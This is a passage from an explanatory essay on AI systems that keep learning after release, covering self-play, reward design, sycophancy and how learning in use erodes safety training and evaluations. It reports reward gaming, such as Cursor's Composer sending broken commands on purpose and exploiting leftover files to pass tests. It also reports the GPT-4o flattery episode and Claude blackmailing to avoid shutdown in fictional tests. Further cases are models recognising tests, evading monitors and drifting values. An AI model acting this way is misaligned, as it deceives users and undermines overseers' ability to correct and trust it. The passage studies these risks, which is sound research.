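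Most of these methods answer the first question. SEAL comes closest to answering the second, though people still decide what it reads and how to test it. These experiments hardly address the third, which matters most for Byrnes's argument. The disasters of 2025 were new to the model, but earthquakes and floods in general were not, and the three skills didn't depend on one another.

Weight updates could in principle overcome the limit that Byrnes sees in notes. Self-distillation can teach a model only what it can already do with the right text in its context. But once training had built the concept of a matrix into the weights, the model would no longer need its lower layers to construct that concept from the context, leaving more layers for eigenvectors. The model could then learn eigenvectors in the same way and move on to something harder. To test this, researchers could take a model that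 had never seen linear algebra, teach it one chapter at a time through weight updates, and compare it with a copy that had all the chapters in its context.

A success would also be evidence against Javed's view that a model has to learn, from the beginning of its training, how to keep learning. LoRA, self-distillation and SEAL all work on finished models, so he is wrong if he means that such models can't learn new facts or narrow skills. He may still be right that they can't keep learning for years.

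### Released models in late 2026

The main chatbots and coding agents still carry lessons from one session to the next mostly through notes, and their weights change when their developers release new versions. The clearest exception is Cursor, which updates its coding model from users' sessions as often as every few hours. Google has shown the most public interest in going further, through Hassabis's remarks and its researchers' work on Hope, while OpenAI and Anthropic have talked more about AI that does AI research.

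Storage is unlikely to hold companies back. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, storing the knowledge from a document took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, regardless of the document's length. At that size, separate adapters for a million users would take about 50 terabytes, which a large company could easily afford. Forgetting is a more serious obstacle, and so is the lack of a reliable learning signal, since in most conversations nobody marks the answers as right or wrong. Companies would also have trouble checking the results. As Chan notes, many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change, and a company with a million adapters would have a million slightly different models to test.

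## What the system learns from when people no longer choose the data

Even if the programmer's coding assistant could update its weights every night without forgetting anything, it would still need a way to determine which parts of the day's work to repeat. Today, people supply most of that information by choosing training examples, writing answer keys and throwing out bad data. If they stopped, the system would need another way to distinguish its better outputs from its worse ones.

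Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it writes 100 answers, 20 right and 80 wrong, and trains on all of them, it learns to keep being right 20% of the time. If a judge first accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the model trains on 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of its new data is right. With a judge that accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the figure is 27%. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves it at 20%, however long the training goes on.

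A verifier can act as the judge, and so can the system's users or the system itself.

### Games, proofs and self-set problems

AlphaZero had a perfect judge, because the rules of chess settle who has won. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a guess at the final result, $v$. Before each move, a search through promising continuations produces better probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules give the true result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training then reduces

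$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}.$$

This corrects the network's guesses about who is winning and makes it more likely to choose the moves the search preferred. With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which variations were worth examining.

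Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the proof checker Lean where AlphaZero used the rules of chess. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm (Google DeepMind, 2024). Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the level of a silver medal. But it needed problems to practise on, and Nature Asia reports that it trained on 80 million statements that it had first translated into formal language.

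A system can also write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model set itself programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise consists of a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$, with one of the three hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The researchers supplied the first exercise, a program that returns whatever it receives. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs each program to check that it works, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output twice. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to know the answers to its own questions.

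As a solver, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As a setter, it earns a reward that depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of attempts in which it solves the exercise:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solves once in eight tries scores 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight scores 0.125. Trivial and impossible exercises score zero. The highest scores therefore go to exercises the model can only just solve, and these have to get harder as the model improves.

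Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table gives average scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Parameters | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 | 35.0, 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 | 40.2, 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 | 40.1, 53.3 |

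The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although the other model had trained on 57,000 examples chosen by people. The largest gains came in mathematics, which the models had not practised. Some of this improvement may reflect ability they already had from pretraining on human text and learned to use through the exercises. Rewarding the model for setting good exercises made less difference. In a separate comparison, a model trained only as a solver averaged 45.4, and one trained in both roles averaged 46.8.

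A Llama model trained this way wrote during one exercise that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. One odd sentence is weak evidence of a real aim, but the training could not discourage such statements because the reward did not depend on the aims the model expressed.

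A verifier can confirm that an answer is right, but not that the problem was worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that this limitation matters when such a system runs for a long time. One copy of a model, the Conjecturer, wrote practice problems in Lean to help another copy, the Solver, prove about 3,300 target problems. When its reward depended only on how often the Solver succeeded, the Conjecturer began to write long, convoluted statements full of alternatives joined by "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the targets. The Solver could prove many of them but learned little that helped with the targets.

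Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the Guide, which prevented this decline by scoring practice problems for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. People wrote the Guide's instructions after reading problems from a long trial run and noting what was wrong with them.

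*Survive or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that the choice of problems matters more than the reward. When a strict filter controlled which of the model's self-set tasks entered training, training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one based only on whether the model agreed with itself. Without the filter, none of these rewards kept it stable. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that collapse is the default if either the filter or the reward fails. This goes further than the experiment, where a strict filter was enough to keep training stable.

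Verifiers can also have gaps. Cursor creates training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program. Its coding model, Composer, earns a reward if it restores the feature and the program's tests pass. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once used a leftover cache file to work out how a deleted function had been declared. Another time it decompiled old Java code to reconstruct a missing piece. These workarounds passed the tests just as real programming would, but Cursor caught them with AI monitoring tools.

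### What users reward

Most work has no automatic test, but much of it has users who react to the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on these reactions. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens from sessions with it, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. If the new version does well enough on a set of tests, Cursor releases it and begins again. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated settings, but it finds programmers much harder to simulate than their computers.

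In a trial with real users, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor threw out any example in which the model had sent an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files, so Composer learned to send broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, which meant it never received a bad score for those attempts. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until staff noticed and changed the reward.

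Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but if it cheats on a task for a programmer who needs working code, the programmer will complain. They treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report. This is a good argument where users can recognise a failure, though in both of these cases staff still had to repair the reward. It is much weaker where users like an answer that is bad for them.

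In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

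Before the release, the update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It had used user approval both to help train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

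In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to use thumbs-up ratings at all. OpenAI's staff chose this signal and could remove it, so this was not autonomous learning. A system that learned from its users without staff involvement would receive the same ratings, but there would be no expert testers to feel uneasy about the result.

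Frequent updates can turn even a mild preference for flattery into a large change. Suppose the programmer's assistant also reviews designs, and whenever it finds a flaw it either flatters the designer or corrects her. Users approve of flattery 75% of the time and of correction 60% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use a standard formula that fits this case. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and a larger $\beta$ means a smaller step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If $r$ is the average approval and $\beta = 10$, each update multiplies the odds of flattery by

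$$\frac{e^{0.1 \times 0.75}}{e^{0.1 \times 0.60}} = e^{0.1 \times 0.15} \approx 1.015.$$

If the assistant flatters 5% of the time at first, the odds are 1 to 19. They become even after

$$n = \frac{\ln 19}{0.1 \times 0.15} \approx 196$$

updates. At one update every five hours, the assistant would flatter half the time after 41 days, and 95% of the time after another 41.

No single update would look alarming. The first would raise flattery from 5% to 5.07%. Over the first 41 days, average approval would climb from 60.75% to 67.5%, so anyone who judged the assistant by its ratings would see steady improvement.

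Another reward signal can counteract users' preference for flattery. Suppose an accuracy test gives correction 0.20 more reward than flattery. This outweighs the users' preference of 0.15, so flattery becomes rarer. If staff then halve the test's weight, it gives correction only 0.10 more reward, and flattery spreads again, reaching half of all answers in about 123 days. Real training is noisier, but OpenAI describes a similar change in the balance between its signals.

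### Whether a model can judge its own work

A model that could judge its own answers would not need tests or ratings. Quintin Pope, whom Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks autonomous learning "basically requires there to be a generator-discriminator gap", meaning that a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Such a system can write many answers, score them and train on the best.

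Byrnes agrees but thinks Pope overlooks that the judge can improve too, as mathematicians' discernment does with practice. One of his examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, yet rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics almost alone. Byrnes credits Grothendieck's discernment, which works a little like a loss function in the mind. It leaves a person confused and unsatisfied until she finds a better way to think about something, and lets her recognise it when she does.

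He also imagines a cynic who doubts that people have this ability. The cynic thinks that philosophy, economics and military strategy, which have no reliable outside test, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years, and that armies give up old strategies only after many disasters. Byrnes sees some truth in this but finds it much too strong. Evolution works through outside tests alone, but only because it involves an extraordinary amount of trial and error. He compares experiments in science to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to work out which experiment to run and what its result means. If he is right, a system with good tests but poor discernment could learn quickly only where its failures do little harm.

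Models that learn from their own judgment have so far improved for a while and then stalled or got worse. He et al. tried several rewards that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. One is a majority vote, which treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. A small model trained this way at first did as well on mathematics tests as one trained on true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Some rewards for confidence led the model to write very short answers, and others led it to repeat itself.

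The formula from the flattery example explains the collapse. A majority vote raises the odds of the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, training will make it increasingly confident in the wrong one. He et al. also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Its usual answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them, and on the other 22 it just became more confident.

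Training on 128 problems or fewer caused no collapse, and training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong even improved the model's scores on other tests. He and colleagues suspect that so few problems change the model only locally. This kind of training may therefore be better suited to adapting quickly to a new task than to learning indefinitely.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a true answer key adds. The researchers used puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people always lie and which always tell the truth. Google's Gemma 3 model judged each of its own solutions several times, and the researchers kept only those on which its verdicts mostly agreed. These are the results for the version with 4 billion parameters.

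| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Its own verdicts, with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Several rounds of its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Its own verdicts, easy puzzles first | 44.8% |
| True answers | 53.3% |

The shortfall was largest on the hardest puzzles, which involved six to eight people. The model solved 19.7% of these after three rounds of training on its own verdicts, but 30.2% after one such round followed by one with true answers. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judgment may bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

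Model size made a great difference, however. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from its own judgments, while a 12-billion-parameter model using feedback and revision reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. Far larger models might need even less outside help with puzzles like these, though Qi and colleagues found only modest gains, and sometimes losses, on more realistic reasoning tasks.

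Pope's account fits the way these gains level off. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats improvement as driven by the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks answers, so progress slows as the gap narrows. But some models have no such gap. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that favour their own outputs and models that do worse after trying to correct themselves.

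Besides a gap, Byrnes's idea requires the judge to keep improving without an answer key. There is a little evidence that this can happen, since Gemma judged solutions more accurately after one round of training on its own verdicts. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that models that learn to produce better answers don't become correspondingly better at checking them, although learning to check does improve their answers. A model that practised only solving could therefore reach a point where it can't reliably judge its own solutions. Repeating the same material won't help for long either. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from its data, further training amounts to copying itself.

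### Where a system could learn on its own now

Autonomous learning is already feasible in games, formal mathematics and much of programming. It also works where a simple calculation can check an answer that is hard to find. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and check their own sums. The score of a model that already followed instructions well rose from just over 60% to over 80%, without the collapse that followed majority votes. In all these fields, somebody still has to make sure the system practises on useful problems and doesn't find a way round the checks.

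Products with many users come next, though Cursor's staff still design and repair the rewards. Programming suits this method because an edit that stays in the code probably works. A chatbot that advises someone on her marriage may learn only that she liked the advice. In law, military strategy and business, outcomes may take years and depend on much besides the advice, so a system would have to rely mainly on its own judgment. The experiments so far give little reason to think it could do so for long.

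Skills learned in fields where answers can be checked might carry over to fields where they can't. In the Absolute Zero experiment, practice at coding improved performance in mathematics, but the two subjects are closely related. By January 2025, Byrnes had heard that early reasoning models got better at new science problems and slightly worse at poetry. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people often learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their answers imperfectly. They expect that the Guide would also have to learn when the problems are hardest, which would require something like the discernment Byrnes describes.

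Some parts of AI research are easier to check than others. As Lermen observes, a coding score is much easier to check than honesty. A system that learned on its own from coding scores would have its skills corrected much more than its goals.

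## Whether learning in use undoes safety training and testing

A company that releases a frozen model can do its safety work last. It builds up the model's abilities, then trains it to be honest and refuse dangerous requests, tests it, and releases exactly what it tested. Subramani and colleagues, in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, call this the "last-mover advantage". Learning in use would end this advantage, because the system would keep learning after the safety training and tests.

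Learning in use would weaken testing most directly. Automated tools can now test a model in thousands of invented scenarios before release. But a system with months of memories acts partly on them, and testers would struggle to invent months of convincing ones, in which one event leads to another as in a real job. Developers also leave dangerous material out of the training data, and learning in use would make this precaution less effective because the system could pick up the missing knowledge later. A malicious user could also supply it piece by piece, which is harder for a filter to detect than a whole dataset submitted at once.

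Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that safety tests and the reinforcement learning that aligns a model are too expensive for companies to repeat after every update. The cost of training may be less of an obstacle than she thought, since Cursor already runs a round of reinforcement learning about every five hours. But Cursor rewards useful code, and training a model for honesty that often would require an equally cheap way to score honesty.

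### Three ways a system's values could change

Safety training is meant to give a system certain values, and Subramani and colleagues describe three ways in which learning in use could change them. One is that developers would no longer control what the system generalizes from. When a company trains a model, it can remove exercises that reward cheating and include enough examples of good conduct, but a system that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. Lawyers who bill by the hour can likewise become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. In one experiment that Subramani and colleagues cite, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. An agent that gets better at that task also gets better at concealment, whether or not its developers want it to.

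The system might also revise its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian and conclude that those intuitions were mostly about maximizing welfare. The new principle could lead her to care more about animals or, in an extreme version, to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

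Several things could prompt an AI to reflect on its values. It may find that being helpful conflicts with being honest, or face a situation that nobody's stated preferences cover. Its beliefs about the world may also change in ways that affect what it values. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, decided that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's. An AI that valued the welfare of conscious beings, and then decided that consciousness doesn't exist, would have to work out what it still valued. Developers may also ask for such reflection. In its constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character they should have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach values it endorses after careful thought.

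Byrnes could not decide whether an inventive AI would reconsider its own motives. Subramani and colleagues expect that it would, but admit that several other researchers disagree. They argue that working out how to achieve a goal often means deciding whether to pursue smaller goals along the way, so a capable agent will be used to questioning goals. That makes it plausible that an agent could question its main goals, but not that it would. Learning in use clearly changes how long such conclusions last. When a session ends, a chatbot with no memory loses whatever it decided about its values, while a system that keeps learning could act on the same conclusion for months.

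Values could also spread between copies of a system through a shared memory or shared weight updates, which would help copies doing similar jobs learn faster. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that this sharing favours values that include a desire for long-term influence, because only a copy with that desire has a reason to pass its values on to future copies. Even if such values first arose in one copy by a rare accident, they could become common in the shared memory.

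Something similar already happens through people. Adele Lopez has described chatbot characters that persuade users to post text that recreates the same character in other people's chats. OpenAI's agents exchanged methods directly on their message board. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that in controlled tests, agents that began well aligned drifted towards successful rule-breaking strategies, and that these strategies spread through groups of agents. But copying a successful strategy is simpler than deliberately planting one's values in a shared memory, so this supports only part of Mallen's argument.

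Subramani and colleagues consider all these changes much more dangerous if updates can take the system arbitrarily far from the tested version and nobody can read what it has learned. They therefore think companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public. Companies might instead use them internally for the hardest research and sell tested snapshots. The risk would then arise mainly inside the companies.

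### What further training does to a model

Training on harmless data can change how a model behaves. Chan quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning on "benign and commonly used datasets" can weaken a model's safety training. She also mentions that Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects more broadly in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four models that had already had alignment training, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. Some versions learned by imitating worked answers, and others by reinforcement learning from an automatic check of their own answers. The researchers then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and accepting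 correction or shutdown.

Imitation changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, ranging from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and clearly shifted 18 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour. Reinforcement learning changed the scores by only 1.53 points on average and clearly shifted three. This is reassuring for systems that would learn from rewards, but the rewards here came from correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which leave less room for flattery or deception than users' ratings do.

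Imitation improved the scores almost as often as it worsened them, so ordinary training seems to disturb a model's alignment without consistently worsening it. Even so, this disturbance makes earlier safety tests less accurate. Elcock and colleagues also found that some behaviours partly recovered later in training while the model's internal state kept moving further from its starting point, so a model that passes its old tests again may be rather different from the one that first passed them.

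Training on bad behaviour does more consistent damage. A model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, can start to give harmful advice or deceive people in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues produced it at OpenAI by training a model to give bad medical advice (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). The model's scores then fell further on two general tests of alignment than on health questions.

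Models can also reach this state by learning to cheat in training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms that a model that learns to exploit flaws in its reward becomes more misaligned in other ways. Two remedies worked. One was to train on exercises without such flaws. The other, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave without being told to. Training the model on documents that described the cheating more favorably failed, even though tests suggested that the model had accepted what they said. Products that learn from their users are also exposed to this risk. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to cheat by sending broken commands on purpose. Developers of such products can't remove every flaw from the reward in advance, because they don't know what users will ask for.

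In these experiments, researchers chose the harmful data or the flawed exercises. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system would become less safe if it was only trying to improve itself, a change they call "misevolution". They found that the Absolute Zero models, which train on programming exercises they set themselves, all gave more unsafe answers after this training than before. They then repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, although the exercises contained nothing openly harmful.

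Some of these models began as base models, without the post-training that teaches refusal, so they had little safety training to lose. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks it has recently failed, is better evidence. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites.

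### What accumulated notes do

Notes that an agent writes for itself can also weaken safety, without any change in its weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, three rounds of practice at repairing software. After each round, the agent wrote notes on strategies that had worked for fixing ordinary programs. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

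The same researchers simulated a customer-service agent for 100 conversations and tested it after every ten. It behaved well until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. Some time after round 50, it had given a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This suggests that safety can fail abruptly, after a single bad lesson, when an agent learns through notes, whereas it declines gradually when learning changes the weights. But each test had only ten questions, and the comparison is between different models doing different jobs.

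A longer experiment has to separate the effect of the notes from changes in the work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show why, with an agent that answered the real emails of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's mistakes accumulated as the months passed, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. So Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents the same test requests at every stage. They counted a failure, $U(x, \ell) = 1$, if the agent answered request $x$ unsafely with a memory of its first $\ell$ tasks, answered it safely with no memory, and had taken the unsafe content from that memory. Otherwise $U(x, \ell) = 0$. For a fixed set $T$ of requests, the failure rate is

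$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} U(x, \ell).$$

The researchers tested eight kinds of memory on simulated office work at a medical practice and a university, with about 4,000 tasks in each and 40 test requests at every stage. For designs that searched widely through old material, the failure rate rose with the number of tasks and reached between 0.3 and 0.5. For a design that used mainly recent messages, it stayed roughly level, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The rise mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the tasks, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

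These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose requests on which at least one design had failed in a trial run. With randomly chosen requests, the rate also rose but stayed lower. Many of the failures also had little to do with values. For example, a well-meaning assistant could put one patient's details into a reply to another, or use an old address after someone had corrected it, if its memory supplied the wrong document.

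A test of coding agents comes closer to measuring caution. Each agent had written itself a note on how to do a routine job, and following the note would expose passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed passwords more often as the notes grew, and no agent pointed out the danger. The researchers suspect that safety instructions have less effect in a longer context, and that routine notes about settings and services make passwords seem unremarkable. Claude Opus 4.6 was affected least. GPT-5.4 reached a failure rate of 10% with one program and 30% with another, so the software around the model also matters. The test had only 20 jobs, so a single failure changes the rate by five percentage points.

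*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored facts about users. The median failure rate was 53% on tests of whether a model would bring up a memory where it didn't belong, and 97% on tests of whether its memories would lead it to reinforce a user's biases.

The results for notes are in some ways worse than those for weights, but people can delete a bad note and keep the rest. A company that restores old weights loses everything the system has learned since.

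### Safety training that lasts

Further training need not erase good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which Claude could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on examples of Claude resisting such temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included Claude's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although these texts weren't about blackmail.

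The effect of the documents also lasted. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller model more reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on the documents still did better than the others. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages it.

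In a harder test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. One had first been through reinforcement learning in which 5% of the material rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The other had not yet had any of that reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
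|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health questions for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training did little to prevent the model from learning bad medicine, but it did much more to stop the damage from spreading. This fits Chan's speculation that networks might hold some beliefs more firmly than others, much as the philosopher W. V. Quine thought people hold on to logic while experience changes their more peripheral beliefs. However, the comparison model had skipped all of the reinforcement learning, not just the 5% about good traits, so a long course of reinforcement learning on other material might have had the same effect.

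The most direct test so far came in November 2026. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, examples and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that told it to be honest, avoid harm and never cheat on a test. They then rewarded it for breaking these rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests when they were rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this second training, gpt-oss-20b without the constitution training gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the versions with it. After 120 steps there was hardly any difference.

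The versions with a constitution were also more likely to reason that their rules didn't apply before giving a harmful answer, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". They did this in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In another experiment, with programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating, the versions with a constitution also learned to cheat, and automatic monitors caught fewer of their cheats. Character training could therefore make bad behaviour harder to detect once a model has learned it. Some effects of the training survived, since these versions still cheated less on written tasks unlike the ones in training, and after the harmful-request training they lied hardly more often than before.

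Together, the three experiments suggest that good character survives later training that supports it and limits how far a bad lesson spreads, but does not prevent the particular behaviour that new training rewards. If so, whether a system that learns at work keeps its good character would depend heavily on whether the work rewards breaking the rules. A bookkeeping assistant might stay honest for a long time if its users want correct accounts, but might not if they want lower tax bills.

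Companies could also repeat the safety training. Subramani and colleagues suggest a little character training every day, before the system goes back to work. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the general problem as one of satisfying people's current preferences without losing behaviour that earlier checks approved. In simplified form, training would minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta),$$

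where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}$ measures how badly the model meets current preferences, $R$ measures how far it has moved from its approved behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A small $\lambda$ lets old safeguards fade. A large one makes it hard to correct the model when laws change or someone discovers that the approved behaviour was wrong. Elcock and colleagues found the same trade-off when they penalised two models for moving away from their original behaviour. The strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but it reduced improvements as well as harm.

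The evidence that repeated training works is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts while rewarding harmful answers to mathematics problems. This slowed the harm, but the models still answered 65% of the harmful requests after 120 steps. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model a short course of safety training after it had trained itself. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. By contrast, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users became more engaged while safety held up across 15 successive versions of a chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, the longest run of real updates among these studies. However, the developers managed every update, so this is stronger evidence about careful retraining by people than about a system that chooses what it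 learns.

Learning in use could also make some faults quicker to correct. If a system mishandled a new kind of request, its developers could train it on the right response the same day instead of waiting for the next version, even if the mistake was one they had not tested for. A system that remembered its past work could also give a fuller account of it, provided it was honest, whereas some current models lose their earlier reasoning before anyone asks them to explain it. Subramani and colleagues consider these benefits real but note that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good conduct equally well.

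### How a test result expires

Tests before release work because the released model is the same as the tested one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to illustrate what happens when the two differ. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with attacks on known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

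Over the next six months, the test results could go out of date in three ways. CodeBot could become better at attacks by talking to security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It could find that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and learn to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more carefully than others, in which case repeating the tests would not reveal the other two changes. All three changes could happen without anyone attacking CodeBot.

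CodeBot is only a thought experiment, but experiments support parts of it. Self-training made SEAgent stop refusing, and a customer-service agent learned from one high rating to give in. In January 2026 the initiative still thought that continual learning at scale was some way off for the most advanced models. Two months later Cursor described its five-hour cycle, although it tests each version before releasing it.

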